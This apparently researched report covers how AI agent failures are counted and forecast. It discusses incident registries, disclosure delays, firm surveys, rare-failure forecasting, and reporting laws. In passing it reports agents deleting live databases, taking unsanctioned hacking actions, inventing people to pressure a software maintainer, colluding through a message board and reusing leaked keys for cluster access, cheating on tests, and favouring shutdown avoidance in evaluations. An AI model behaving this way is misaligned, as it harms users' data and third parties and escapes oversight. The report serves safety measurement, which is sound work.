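In the collection, 24% of events hurt someone. This figure averages two groups where harm is nearly universal and two where it is nearly absent, so it is a poor estimate of the chance of harm in almost any single event. It also depends on how many records each group contributes. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share would fall to 19% even if the agents people use stayed the same.

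One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Excluding that website raises the share of records involving realised harm to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

When no attacker is involved, a failure usually becomes public because it hurt someone, so the 89% in the second row doesn't measure danger either. A developer whose agent nearly deleted a database but asked first has little reason to post about it.

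The same problem affects the comparison between fully autonomous agents and those that needed approval for important actions. Realised harm appears in 54% of the records on the first group and only 8% of those on the second, but 23 of the 25 records on approval-gated agents are reported vulnerabilities or demonstrations, which hardly ever involve harm. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full collection as if every group had the same mix of records, and got 45% for fully autonomous systems and 41% for approval-gated ones. The second figure depends on only three approval-gated cases from real use, so the registry can't be used to settle whether approval prevents harm, and it may still help a great deal.

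### Databases built from news

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor cover all kinds of AI, but they define incidents differently. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* describes the AI Incident Database's approach, in which an incident is a harm or near harm and an "issue" is a risk of one. The OECD uses "incident" only for actual harm, and its monitor also tracks hazards. An agent that nearly wiped a server could therefore be an incident in the first database and a hazard in the second.

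The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor also select cases differently. The database uses human editors, who follow a guide to check that the report concerns a specific event, that the harm would not have happened but for the AI, and that it went beyond ordinary friction. The OECD monitor starts from an automated news service, whose articles the OECD doesn't vouch for. The service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

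Duplicates are a constant problem when counting incidents from news reports. The editors' guide warns against mistaking a later article, lawsuit or correction for a new event. The high-profile Hugging Face intrusion produced all three for months, and a careless editor would record it as a dozen incidents.

A single record can also stand for a very large number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 records for 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composite accounts, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. The same counting problem applies to agents, although this search covered only chatbots.

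Mengesha and colleagues treat the harm recorded in incident registries as a minimum. They note that news coverage favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English and neglects slow or diffuse harm. The deletion of a company's database readily makes the news, but 13,000 misplaced screenshots did so only because a security firm went looking.

News-based collections probably overrepresent recent events too, since an agent failure from 2023 that nobody wrote about at the time is unlikely to be reported now. The Agent Incident Registry, which uses news among other sources, has a single record from 2022. There were far fewer agents then and far fewer people looking for their failures, and the registry's records aren't enough to tell how much each contributed to the low count.

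Incident registries' totals have grown. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports over 750 incidents in that database, and the deletion of Matt Shumer's files in July 2026 became incident 1671. CYGNVS (2026), which sells software for managing AI incidents, cites 596 incidents in the OECD monitor for January 2026 alone, three times as many as a year earlier. The OECD figure covers all AI incidents, including those involving biased models and invented facts, so it is a poor measure of how many agents failed.

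### Smaller lists of agent failures

Smaller lists that cover only agents are easier to interpret but much more selective. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. Eighteen came from METR's own tests, two from anonymous companies and 24 from public documents. METR believes most of the public cases happened during real use.

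Of those 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic probably accounts for most of the list because it described individual incidents in enough detail for METR to include them, so the list is a poor guide to which developer's agents behaved worst. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch.

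Many cases can be left out even when all of them are available. In its own tests, METR found more than 100 solutions in which a model had cheated, but kept only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

The security vendor PointGuard AI (2026) had nearly 80 AI security incidents in its tracker by February 2026. The tracker draws partly on the AI Incident Database, and the Agent Incident Registry also searches incident databases. Adding up the lists would therefore count some events two or three times, and finding an event in several of them doesn't confirm that it happened.

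### Seventy days to disclosure

Another vendor, Manifold Security, has compiled a ledger that is more useful for measuring delay. It covers publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend, ranging from sandbox escapes to attacks through software suppliers. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger had 59 entries by 30 October 2026, for incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median delay before disclosure was 70 days.

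Only 24% of the 59 disclosures (about 14) fully explained the root cause, and 12% identified the exact model and version. Ezell and colleagues trace an agent's failure from how developers trained and designed the system, through the conditions and inputs it met, to its errors in observing, deciding and acting. It is nearly impossible for an outsider who doesn't know which model was involved to test whether training or design contributed to the failure.

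A lag this long makes recent months look safer than they were. The ledger had no incidents from October, but very few would have been public by the 30th even if October was an ordinary month.

The size of this effect can be worked out with an assumption about the lags. Suppose every incident eventually becomes public and the lags follow an exponential distribution, which means that half of the incidents still hidden come out in each successive 70 days. Then:

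**share public after *a* days = 1 − 2^(−a/70)**

An incident that happened exactly 70 days ago has a 50% chance of being public, and more recent incidents are less likely to be public. If incidents occurred at a steady rate over the last 70 days, the share still hidden is the average of 2^(−a/70) over ages a from 0 to 70 days, which is (1 − ½) / ln 2, or about 0.72. About 28% of those incidents would be public.

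The next table applies the same calculation to 30-day periods, with an invented rate of 20 incidents in each.

| Age of the incidents | Share public | Public, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 150–180 days | 80% | 16 |
| 120–150 days | 74% | 15 |
| 90–120 days | 65% | 13 |
| 60–90 days | 52% | 10 |
| 30–60 days | 36% | 7 |
| 0–30 days | 13% | 3 |

Anyone who plotted the last column would see incidents fall by about 80% in six months, although nothing had changed.

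Dividing the number of public incidents by the share expected to be public by now corrects for the delay. If a registry lists 14 incidents from the last 70 days and the expected share is 0.28, the estimated total is 14 / 0.28, or 50. The correction works best for older periods. In the newest row, one extra disclosure raises the estimate by more than seven, so an estimate for the current month is very unreliable.

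### Why the median is probably too short

The correction depends on the 70-day median, which has the same bias as an average of detection lags because recent incidents are included only if they were disclosed quickly. An incident from 1 September could be in Manifold's ledger on 30 October only if it was disclosed within 59 days.

The bias can be large. Suppose incidents occurred at a steady rate from July 2025 to the end of October 2026, again with exponential lags. If the true median lag were about 100 days, the median in the ledger would be about 70. Only about 21% of the incidents from the last 70 days would be public, so the 14 known incidents would imply a total of about 67 instead of 50. If incidents were becoming more frequent, more of them would be recent and the bias would be larger.

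One way to reduce it is to use only incidents at least a year old, so that all but the slowest disclosures have had time to appear. For Manifold's ledger, that would leave only the first four months, which contain few cases and may reflect outdated disclosure habits.

Another correction is to give long lags more weight. An incident that took 300 days to surface could appear in the data only if it happened in roughly the first six months of the period, whereas one that took five days could have happened at almost any point. Each 300-day case should therefore count about 2.6 times as much as a five-day case. This weighting can't account for lags longer than the period.

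Real disclosures don't follow a smooth curve either. A company that reviews its logs can disclose a year's worth of failures within weeks, as OpenAI did, so a correction based on earlier reporting lags would have underestimated how many were hidden before the review. Such a correction also can't estimate how many incidents will never become public.

### Surveys of firms

Surveys can capture some of the incidents that registries miss, since a company can admit to an incident in a survey without making it public. These surveys cover agents that customers use, and they give far higher numbers than the registries suggest.

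The largest comes from Vorlon. Help Net Security's *Vorlon adds forensics and response to secure AI agents* (2026) covers the company's new product for recording agents' actions. Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) covers a survey by the software company Gravitee of organisations already using agents. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident” in the last year* reports a poll by the business software company ServiceNow and mentions another by the security firm Salt Labs. Claw Times describes research by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the vendor Token Security.

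| Sponsor | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vorlon | 500 US security leaders | At least one "SaaS or AI ecosystem" security incident in 2025 | 99.4% |
| Gravitee | 919 organisations | A "confirmed or suspected" security incident involving agents in the past year | 88% |
| ServiceNow | Cybersecurity leaders, on UK firms | An agent-related security incident in the past year | 88% |
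| Cloud Security Alliance and Token Security | Organisations | A cybersecurity incident caused by agents in the past 12 months | 65% |
| Salt Labs | Enterprises | Having seen an agent do something unintended or unauthorised | Nearly half |

Vorlon's question covered SaaS, which is software that a company rents over the internet, so it could include incidents with no agent involved, such as a stolen password for an online service. In this survey of one country in one year, 497 of the 500 firms (99.4%) reported an incident, which is more than the number of records in the Agent Incident Registry.

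The shares fall as the questions become more specific to agents, but the samples also differ, so wording may not be the only reason. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reported a lower share for the UK than ServiceNow did. The question covered agents that had affected a firm's business or customers.

Including "suspected" incidents can greatly increase the survey's figure, because a firm needs only one false alarm to answer yes. Suppose 40% of firms had a real incident, and 80% of the other 60% investigated something that turned out to be harmless. Then 88% of firms would answer yes (40% plus 48%). Most people will remember only the headline of Intelligibberish's article, which omits "confirmed or suspected".

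Asking about "at least one" incident has a similar effect, even if every incident is real. In ServiceNow's poll, about nine in ten firms ran at least 100 agents. If each agent had an independent 2% chance of an incident in a year, a firm with 100 agents would have an 87% chance of at least one. A firm could answer yes even if 98 of its 100 agents had no incidents all year.

Security leaders can also miss incidents. Only 53% of those in ServiceNow's poll said they had a full, accurate record of every agent in production, and 24% had found unregistered agents running. So the surveys may overcount suspected incidents and undercount hidden ones, and it isn't clear which error is larger. Most of the sponsors sell tools for controlling agents, which is a reason to check the full questionnaire before relying on any of these figures.

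### The missing denominator

Registries are good evidence that a particular kind of failure can happen. The Agent Incident Registry contains 92 failures with no attacker involved, including destructive commands and posts that nobody asked for, and 87 of them caused actual harm. Kumar and colleagues compared these cases with InjecAgent, a widely used safety test in which all 1,054 cases involve an attacker who plants instructions in material the agent reads. A company that relied on InjecAgent alone would never test for what happened to PocketOS, where the agent deleted a live database without an attacker.

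The records are also good evidence of how failures become public, which made it possible to interpret the 24%. They are much weaker evidence about prevention, because the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't establish whether a safeguard worked.

These collections cannot show how often agents fail, because none of them includes the number of runs. The same 81 cases of realised harm could mean that about one run in 123,000 led to a publicly known harm, if there were 10 million runs, or about one in 123 million, if there were 10 billion.

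Some tests give a failure rate, which a registry's total can't provide without the number of runs. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8%, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. That rate can't be applied to products, because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards.

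For customer use, the total number of runs would be only a start, because a run that summarises a document can't delete a database. Mengesha and colleagues recommend specifying who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. For agents, this might mean asking how many runs per month destroyed data the user wanted to keep, counting only runs in which a coding agent could write to a live database.

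When nobody can count exposure directly, they suggest estimating it from partial sources, or giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

Better reporting would mostly improve the count of incidents, which is the numerator of an incident rate. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a plan by more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and CrowdStrike, under which members would have to disclose certain mishaps and keep detailed records. Mandatory reports could capture failures that companies would rather keep quiet. But aviation has collected reports for decades, and Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA still says its voluntary scheme can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen.

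The developers of hosted models are best placed to supply the missing number. Anthropic's study of how people supervise agents drew on millions of interactions, so the company can evidently count agent runs on its own products. It would need operators' help to determine which runs gave the agent access to anything valuable that it could destroy.

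## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A developer can estimate how many failures to expect by multiplying its agents' total number of runs by the failure rate. The rate usually has to come from tests before release, and a test of 1,000 runs will almost certainly not produce a failure that happens once in a million runs.

### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose every run has the same probability p of failing, whatever happens in the others. The probability that N runs all succeed is (1 − p)^N, so:

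**chance of at least one failure in N runs = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

If p is one in a million, this chance is 0.1% over 1,000 runs, about 10% over 100,000, 63% over a million and 95% over three million. An agent that passed 1,000 tests would still probably fail at least once on its first day in use if customers started a million runs that day.

If a test of 1,000 runs produces no failures, a failure rate as high as about 3 in 1,000 is still plausible. This is the 95% upper bound, the rate at which 1,000 runs would produce no failures only 5% of the time, found by solving (1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05. For n runs without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n. At a million runs a day, a rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean 3,000 failures a day. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that.

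Bringing the bound down to one in a million takes three million runs without a failure. If each run lasts ten minutes, that is 57 years of agent time. A developer could do the runs in parallel, but it would have to pay for all of them and repeat them for the next model.

### Waiting for a failure that someone notices

If an agent fails once in a million runs and runs 100,000 times a day, it fails every ten days on average. If people notice 5% of these failures, they notice one every 200 days on average. With ten times as many runs a day, they notice one every 20 days, even though the agent's failure rate is the same.

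Noticing ten times as many failures shortens the wait just as much, and far fewer failures happen in the meantime:

| | Runs a day | Share noticed | Average wait for a noticed failure | Average number of failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 5% | 200 days | 20 |
| Ten times the use | 1,000,000 | 5% | 20 days | 20 |
| Ten times the share noticed | 100,000 | 50% | 20 days | 2 |

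Actual waits vary a lot around these averages. At the starting point, there is a 37% chance of waiting more than 200 days and a 5% chance of waiting more than 600. Few models stay in use that long. If the developer replaces this one after 90 days, it will have had nine failures on average, with a 64% chance that nobody noticed any of them.

### Measuring how close a model comes to failing

The 3/n bound uses only whether each test passed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. All their experiments tested models answering prompts, not agents in customer use.

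A model that refuses a harmful request 999 times in 1,000 will usually pass a single test of that request. The request's elicitation probability, meaning the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, is 1 in 1,000. Another request might have an elicitation probability of 1 in a billion. The model would normally pass a single test of either request, but the first is much more likely to lead to a failure when many people use the model.

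Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast the worst query among a much larger number:

1. They take a small set of queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the future ones and measure each query's elicitation probability p.
2. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and work out how rare each one is. About one query in 1,000 reaches the top score, and about one in 100 reaches the tenth.
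4. They fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithm of their rarity.
5. They extend the line to rarer queries, such as one in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many random draws tends towards one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a is negative. The score that one query in n exceeds is therefore −(log n + b)/a.

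A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, each further tenfold increase shrinks the remaining exponent by a third.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Source |
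|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The best of the 1,000 test queries would almost never succeed, but a million queries are forecast to include at least one that succeeds in about 1 of every 15 attempts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents and, for each question, had a model write 100,000 queries designed to draw out the answer. They made forecasts from a small part of each set and compared them with the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

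Accuracy was lower across the full range of settings, which included forecasts from as few as 100 queries. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have been wrong by more than a thousandfold on average. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was less than two percentage points. The difference between a one-in-a-billion and a one-in-a-million chance of success per query matters little to a company with 10,000 customers, but could matter a lot to one that handles a billion queries a day.

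A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries would produce a harmful answer if the model answered each once. This chance could be high even when no single query produced harmful answers often, so a developer may need to know it as well as the risk from the worst query. The formula for N runs still applies, but with a separate probability for each query in place of the single p. When the researchers used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance for 10,000 to 500,000 queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

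One experiment tested behaviour closer to the failures of agents. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that a company gives a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then asked multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy the model's own data elsewhere. The average forecast error was five percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller in the cases where a forecast matters most, when no system prompt in the small set had made the model favour the bad option. In those cases, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. Choosing an answer to a multiple-choice question is also very different from carrying out the action with real tools.

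Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries happen to rank highest. They also drew the small and large sets from the same source, so they tested only an increase in the number of queries, not a change in what people ask.

### When the tests lack the dangerous kind of input

Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that a test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred.

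Jones and colleagues' line can sometimes bridge that gap, but only if the dangerous prompts continue the pattern of the merely difficult ones. If they are a different kind of prompt, the highest scores in the test all come from ordinary prompts. Those scores may contain almost no information about the dangerous prompts, so a better way of drawing the line won't help. The PocketOS deletion is an example, because a coding agent could complete thousands of routine test tasks without ever encountering a failed login and a file containing a token with access to everything in the same task.

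Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast could also fail on real prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one example, which they picked because the error was large, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

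This seems to conflict with Jones and colleagues' results, where most forecasts were not too low. Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis offers a likely explanation. Fitting a line to ten random points by the usual method tends to make the forecast slightly too high for any model. Two other errors depend on the model. The true pattern may curve away from the line in either direction, and a dangerous kind of input missing from the test always makes the forecast too low. On the toxic prompts, these errors were evidently larger than the upward bias.

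### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model so that the existing forecasting method works. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks at random into a small "fit" set and a large "deployment" set. They use the fit set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, measure the error and adjust the model to reduce it.

A model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. For example, if its worst failures are worse than forecast, raising the risk on ordinary inputs would also make the forecast more accurate. In one experiment, training without a safeguard greatly improved the forecast but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore applies a correction to a task's score only when it would lower the risk.

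The method was tested on a password game, in which a small language model was told never to reveal a secret and then given prompts designed to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts were especially effective attacks that a program had optimised against the model. A small set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, but a large set of 891 usually contained at least one. The test was designed this way to defeat the original forecast.

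Training with the new method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, so the typical error fell about eightfold. Correcting the forecasts afterwards, training the model directly to keep the secret, or doing both reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. Direct training made the worst leak about as unlikely as the new method did, so the new method improved the forecasts more but did not make the model safer than direct training did.

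The only system in either paper that acted over many steps was a simple agent that crossed a grid while avoiding traps. Training it for predictability reduced its squared forecast error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. Predictability training did better only after Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected both sets of forecasts. It then reduced the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training.

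They also developed a version that changes the model as little as possible. On the toxic prompts, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of the 40 sets of prompts held back from training.

These results are encouraging, but the largest model had eight billion parameters and most of the tasks were artificial. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking a password later in its reply. They checked for this in over 8,000 longer replies from each of their 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked in 388 replies and the trained model in none.

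A harder problem is that the training needs examples of the rare, dangerous inputs. The method can make a model's behaviour predictable on a kind of attack the developer already has examples of, but nobody can collect examples of a failure they haven't thought of. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two sources of tasks can look almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if there are enough tasks.

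### From single answers to long runs

Measuring an elicitation probability takes much more computation for agents. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model. An agent can destroy a database through countless sequences of commands, so the developer would have to repeat the whole task and count the failures. In one smaller experiment that used repeated sampling, Jones and colleagues needed at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million answers in total. A million ten-minute agent runs would take 19 years of agent time.

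Partial scores might reduce the number of test runs needed. Schwarzer and Niekum's method improved the forecast in the grid world even when they ran each task only once, because they could score how badly the agent had done. For a coding agent, a developer might record whether it searched for credentials, or whether it prepared a deletion and then stopped. Neither paper shows whether scores like these would follow a straight line.

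An agent's failure rate also depends on how it is used. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful action at each step, a run of 1,000 steps has about a one-in-1,000 chance of including one. Longer tasks therefore make failures more common even if the model stays the same. In its review of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI similarly found that its agents were more likely to join the message board when the tests allowed them more reasoning. Some of the reasoning limits in those tests were far higher than in its products.

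The choice of tasks can matter even more. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved were, on average, nearly 50 times as likely as the others to come up on the message board. A test without them would have given a much lower failure rate for the same model. The rate can also change during training, as it did for the internal research model behind most of the attack, so a measurement from May could be out of date by July.

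### Ten runs in 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published one of the few failure rates for agents on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers a single evaluation in July 2026 in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs (8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, because the agent had sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

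If the runs were independent, a standard calculation would put the true rate somewhere between 4% and 15%. But an average over seven models describes none of them well. The published figures imply the following split:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

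By the 3/n rule, even the clean result for the other five is compatible with a combined rate of up to about 7%.

AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. A low failure rate measured on last year's models would have been poor evidence of how often Mythos 5 would fail.

In July, Anthropic's log review found three break-ins in 141,006 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). That is about one in 47,000, and AISI's rate is nearly 4,000 times higher. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because AISI's count includes failed attempts and Anthropic's agents had internet access only by mistake. If, hypothetically, the mistake affected only 1,000 of the runs, the rate among agents that could do outside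 damage would be 3 in 1,000.

AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions or outside tests.

### When runs are linked

The formula for N runs assumes that one run's failure has no effect on another's. In AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. AISI reports that most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity. They therefore provide much less information than 19 independent failures would, and the range of 4% to 15% is too narrow.

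OpenAI's runs were also linked, and remained so after the attack on Hugging Face. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* explains that agents in a separate evaluation found keys that the attacking agents had left in a shared cache, and used them to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

Agents' failures can be linked even when the agents don't communicate. A single misconfiguration exposed agents from two companies. Anthropic's models mistakenly got internet access in a test environment run by a contractor, Irregular. OpenAI later said its own models had reached the internet in the same way when Irregular tested them, Help Net Security reported.

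A long period without failures is less reassuring when agents are linked, because they can fail together. Suppose failures still average one per million runs, with 100,000 runs a day, but come in groups of 700, roughly the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face. The average gap between groups would be 7,000 days, or 19 years, and a developer would have a 59% chance of seeing no failures in ten years. A thousand tests of isolated agents would also miss the problem if it arises only when agents can reach each other.

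### OpenAI's hundredfold drop

Tests like ExploitGym differ from ordinary use in ways that probably raise the failure rate. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI created an evaluation of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the model did so less than 1% as often with Codex's system prompt and surrounding software as with the lighter instructions OpenAI uses in research. OpenAI also reports that the rate "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's settings.

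A large reduction is plausible, since Codex's instructions tell the model to stay within bounds and the research instructions are much more generic. But OpenAI gives neither the starting rate nor the number of runs alongside these claims, and how far we can trust the ratio depends on both. If 1,000 runs with research settings produced 200 failures and 1,000 runs with product settings produced two, the ratio would be 100, but the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30-fold to 800-fold because a count of two is so small.

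Even a real hundredfold drop might leave many failures. If AISI's 8% rate fell that much, about one run in 1,200 would still involve unsanctioned action, or about 80 of every 100,000 similar runs in a day. Confirming such a low rate would take around 3,700 runs with no unsanctioned action, 30 times as many runs as AISI did. These figures only illustrate the scale, because OpenAI measured its reduction on a different test and customers rarely ask for anything like AISI's challenges.

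The reduction also applies to one kind of failure. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' home directories while running in Codex, usually in full access mode and without automatic review. Customers who build products on OpenAI's models write their own system prompts, so they may not get the same protection either.

### Reliability growth models

Software engineers have long faced a similar problem, and since the 1970s they have used reliability growth models to estimate how many faults remain in a program after testing. The usual idea is that testers find the common faults first, developers fix them, and new faults turn up more and more slowly. In a well-known version by Goel and Okumoto, the expected number of faults found by time t is:

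**faults found by time t = a(1 − e^(−bt))**

Here a is the total number of faults that testers would eventually find, and b determines how quickly they find them. If testers find 40 faults in the first month and 20 in the second, the model predicts that 20 remain, 10 of which they will find in the third month.

The model relies on testing effort staying constant, or on t measuring the amount of testing instead of calendar time. This is a problem for public records of agent failures, because log reviews produced a burst of discoveries from July 2026 onwards. Counting faults per million runs searched would be better than counting them per month.

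The forecasting model also assumes that each repair removes a fault without adding another. Some repairs to agents come close to this. Once Replit had separated its test and live databases, an agent confined to the test database could no longer wipe the live one. But retraining an AI model can change its behaviour on every task. OpenAI suspects that training meant to protect its models against malicious instructions led an agent to write scripts for secretly copying email. When a developer replaces the AI model every few months, much of the old fault record no longer applies.

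A developer could still use these models for the software around an agent, such as its permissions, sandbox and deletion controls, which changes more predictably than the AI model. The tests would need to resemble real use. Otherwise, the curve flattens because the tests can't reveal any more faults, and customers find the rest.

### Forecasts by judgement

Experts can consider things that a formula leaves out, such as a new product or a change in how companies use agents. In *Predictions 2026*, the research firm Forrester forecast that an agentic AI deployment would cause a public breach that year and lead to employees losing their jobs. Explaining the forecast, its analyst Paddy Harrington warned that without the right guardrails, autonomous agents may sacrifice accuracy for speed (Infosecurity Magazine, *Forrester*, 2025).

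The first half of the prediction has arguably come true. The Hugging Face intrusion was a very public breach, but it came from a developer's test rather than a deployment in the usual sense. The 13,000 company screenshots that agents posted to GitHub came from ordinary use, but may not count as a breach, depending on the definition. Dismissals are harder to check because companies seldom announce why someone left.

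Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI took responsibility, argues that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already pointed to models becoming capable of such attacks. Forecasting how often agents will use this ability without permission is a different problem, because a benchmark of skill doesn't show whether a capable model would attack in one run in five or one in five million.

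In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 forecasters considered whether such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026, when the question closed and resolved. Because the question concerned deliberate attacks by governments, neither answer would be much evidence about agents that cause unintended harm.

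The question *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* (2026), on the forecasting site Metaculus, is about whether the agents in the Hugging Face incident also copied any of OpenAI's model weights, the files that contain a trained model. In early September 2026, 14 forecasters put the chance of confirmation at 7%. Because the question requires confirmation, a low number could mean that the agents probably didn't take the weights, or that nobody would find out in time if they had.

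## Reporting laws: who must be told, and when

A developer that finds a failure in its own records may have to report it to a government within days, or may have no legal duty to report it at all. The table compares the main legal duties as of December 2026.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Does the public learn of it? | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | National regulators | Not automatically | No, postponed |
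| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | Not automatically | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an authority such as the police | Only through an anonymised yearly summary | Yes |
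| New York's RAISE Act | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Through yearly reports | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority | Only people at high risk have a right to hear | Yes |

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has already happened, so it leaves out near misses, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. High-risk systems are used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, so most coding agents probably wouldn't qualify. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The reporting duty for developers of the most capable general-purpose models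 has applied since August 2025. These developers can also sign a code of practice with fixed reporting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

SB 53 applies to developers whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. A company that only runs an agent built on such a model has no duty to report under the law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office announced New York's 72-hour deadline and the department that would receive reports. The GDPR puts the duty to report a breach on the organisation responsible for the data, whoever or whatever caused it.

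These deadlines, like OpenAI's own disclosure targets, start only when the company learns of the incident, so they can't shorten the time it takes to detect one. California's SB 53, for example, gives developers 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. OpenAI discovered the breach of Australia's Medicare portal 54 days after it happened. If SB 53 had covered that breach, OpenAI could have met the deadline by reporting it as late as 26 August, 69 days after the agent got in.

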